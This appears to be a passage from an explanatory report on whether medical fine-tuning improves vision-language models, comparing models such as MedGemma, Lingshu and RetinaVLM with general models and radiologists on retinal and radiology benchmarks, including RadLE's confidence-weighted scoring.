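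The effect of medical training on MedGemma is harder to isolate because the same comparison did not include its base model. The four-billion-parameter MedGemma averaged 54.8%, slightly more than the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B, although it scored seven points lower on MMMU. But according to *KorMedMCQA-V* (2026), a benchmark based on the Korean medical licensing exam, Google built MedGemma on Gemma 3, which Xu, Chan and colleagues did not test.

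The more recent *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026) covers MedGemma 1.5 4B and Gemma 4 31B, a general-purpose model almost eight times as large. MedGemma 1.5 had the highest AUROC of five models (0.821) on MR-ART, a collection of brain MRI scans with and without motion artefacts. Gemma 4 had the highest on a task about medical devices (0.854). When identifying 18 findings in the text of CT reports, the two models had similar AUROCs (0.934 for MedGemma 1.5 and 0.942 for Gemma 4), but MedGemma 1.5 had much lower balanced accuracy (0.767 compared with 0.899). These results suggest that a small medical model can perform comparably to a far larger general one on some tasks. However, this comparison also cannot isolate the effect of medical training, because Gemma 4 is not MedGemma 1.5's base model.

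### Missing knowledge or lost flexibility

The best argument for medical training is that general training leaves gaps in what a model can recognise in images. A model may have been trained on hundreds of descriptions of fluid under the retina without learning to recognise it on a scan. Lingshu's average gain from medical training was no smaller at 32 billion parameters than at seven billion, which suggests that larger base models still have these gaps. However, familiarity with the test questions could have raised scores equally at both sizes.

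The opposing argument is that fine-tuning can damage abilities that a new task requires. Training changes the same parameters that the base model uses to follow unfamiliar instructions, and medical datasets have a narrow range of questions and answers. Xu, Chan and colleagues found that early training on medical captions temporarily made the model worse at following instructions, and they mixed general images and text into the later stages to preserve its general abilities. A model can also lose the ability to recognise a specific finding, as in the erased-lesion study, where MedScope-4B missed every pneumothorax after training on very few examples.

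Both effects occur, and their balance probably depends on the training mixture. Lingshu's results suggest that a broad mixture can add knowledge without an obvious loss, at least on medical questions.

More medical training also does not always help. Xu, Chan and colleagues gave Lingshu-7B further reinforcement learning on 100,000 medical examples, and its average score hardly changed. Its scores on individual tests changed by between -1.6 and +0.7 points. The same kind of training had raised Med-R1's accuracy on other imaging types by 28 points, but Med-R1 started from a much weaker base model. The researchers hypothesise that reinforcement learning improved Lingshu's written reasoning but not its perception of the images, which may be what limits its accuracy.

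The distinction between medical and general models is also less sharp than their names suggest. Xu, Chan and colleagues point out that the general-purpose InternVL models are trained on large amounts of medical images and text. InternVL3-8B averaged 57.3% on their tests, more than MedGemma and only 4.5 points less than Lingshu-7B. Jeong and colleagues note that the training data for general language models often include PubMed, the main source for most of the medical models they tested. When a medical model ties with its base model, the base model may already have been trained on medical data.

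### Breadth and depth in retinal scans

In *Specialized curricula for training vision language models in retinal image analysis*, Holland, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared broad medical training with training for a single disease, age-related macular degeneration, which is a common cause of blindness in older people. They asked models to write a report on a retinal OCT scan and assign the scan to one of six disease stages. The general medical models were LLaVA-Med and Med-Flamingo, whose training on figures from biomedical articles almost certainly included some retinal scans.

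The researchers' own model, RetinaVLM, has an image encoder that had already learned from retinal scans and the language model Llama 3. They left both unchanged and trained only a network connecting them, in two steps:

1. The model learned from 408,545 questions about 41,926 scans. A language model had generated these from tables of patient information, and most ask whether a particular sign of disease is present. The result is RetinaVLM-Base.
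2. The model then learned from 71,165 questions about just 330 scans. For these, two ophthalmologists had written detailed reports linking the signs to the disease stage and the urgency of referral. The result is RetinaVLM-Specialist.

The table shows the results on 276 new scans. The measure is micro-F1, which is close to the share of scans staged correctly.

| Reader | F1 for disease stage |
|---|---|
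| LLaVA-Med and Med-Flamingo | Significantly below GPT-4o |
| GPT-4o | 0.29 |
| RetinaVLM-Base | 0.33 |
| RetinaVLM-Specialist | 0.63 |
| Junior ophthalmologists | 0.78 |

(The abstract gives 0.33 as the score that RetinaVLM-Specialist improved on, without mentioning RetinaVLM-Base.)

GPT-4o beat both general medical models, so broad medical training did not make up for a weaker model. RetinaVLM-Base did only about as well as GPT-4o, despite training on almost 42,000 retinal scans. Its score nearly doubled after a second training step, which produced RetinaVLM-Specialist. This step used less than 1% as many scans but taught the model to work out the disease stage from the signs in a scan. The comparison between RetinaVLM-Base and RetinaVLM-Specialist is the cleanest in the study because they share the same encoder and language model.

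Part of the improvement came from following the required format. All of RetinaVLM-Specialist's reports ended with one of the six stages, but many from LLaVA-Med, Med-Flamingo and RetinaVLM-Base did not. RetinaVLM-Specialist's score is not a zero-shot result, because the second step trained it on the six stages used in the test.

GPT-4o's reports illustrate the gap between textual and visual knowledge. They used the right terminology, but senior ophthalmologists judged only 4 of 28 to be correct, compared with 18 of 28 for RetinaVLM-Specialist and 25 of 28 for the junior ophthalmologists. GPT-4o regularly reported fluid that was not there and missed every case of two signs that are crucial for recognising certain late stages of the disease.

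The junior ophthalmologists' score of 0.78 may be too high. Two of them graded each scan, and senior colleagues decided only the cases where the two disagreed. If the 0.78 comes from those same grades, any grade the juniors agreed on was counted as correct. Assuming the seniors always sided with one of them, a score of 0.78 would mean the two agreed on only about 56% of scans.

### General models against radiologists

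Medical fine-tuning may not be the best way to identify unseen findings if general-purpose models can diagnose rare diseases that specialised models miss. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading general models on 50 difficult cases. Each case was a single X-ray, CT or MRI image, and the reader had to name the most specific diagnosis without answer options or patient history. A partly correct diagnosis earned half a point. The images came from radiologists at several institutions, and a reverse image search found no copies in public collections.

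| Reader | Score, September 2025 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83% | 75–90% |
| Radiology trainees | 45% | 39–52% |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 20–42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 19–39% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% | 14–33% |
| Grok-4 | 12% | 6–19% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% | 0–3% |

Models had looked better in other tests. AuntMinnie's *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day* describes a study in which OpenAI's o1 correctly answered 56 of 95 questions from a radiology conference (59%), a score comparable to that of expert radiologists. That study compared o1 with only two radiologists, and Datta and colleagues chose cases to separate experts from novices.

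The general models improved quickly. In November 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Singh, 2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% on the same 50 cases. However, the claim that it surpassed trainees is doubtful. Datta and colleagues give the trainees' scores as 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, which would make their overall score about 56% rather than 45%. Their breakdown by body system implies about 55%. If these breakdowns are right, Gemini 3 Pro was still slightly behind the trainees. With only 50 cases, the difference could be due to chance whichever trainee score is correct.

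A second version of the exam, RadLE 2.0, has 200 cases and also tests whether a model expresses less confidence when it is likely to be wrong. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum score is 2,000, which works out at ten points a case. A reader who answered every case with full confidence and got 120 right would score 400, while one who gave 90 correct answers with full confidence and declined the other 110 would score 900.

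Radiologists scored 988.7 on this measure, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro led the models and nearly matched the radiologists. As of late 2026, the best general models on this exam are close to radiologists at naming difficult diagnoses but worse at detecting their own mistakes. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models than those The Decoder names, so the gap may already be smaller.

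The medical models in RadLE 2.0 did much worse than the leading general models. They attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence. This does not show that medical training harmed them, because open medical models tend to be far smaller than the leading commercial models, and many open general-purpose models had the same problem. Testing each medical model's base model on the same 200 cases would show whether fine-tuning made it more accurate, more overconfident or both.
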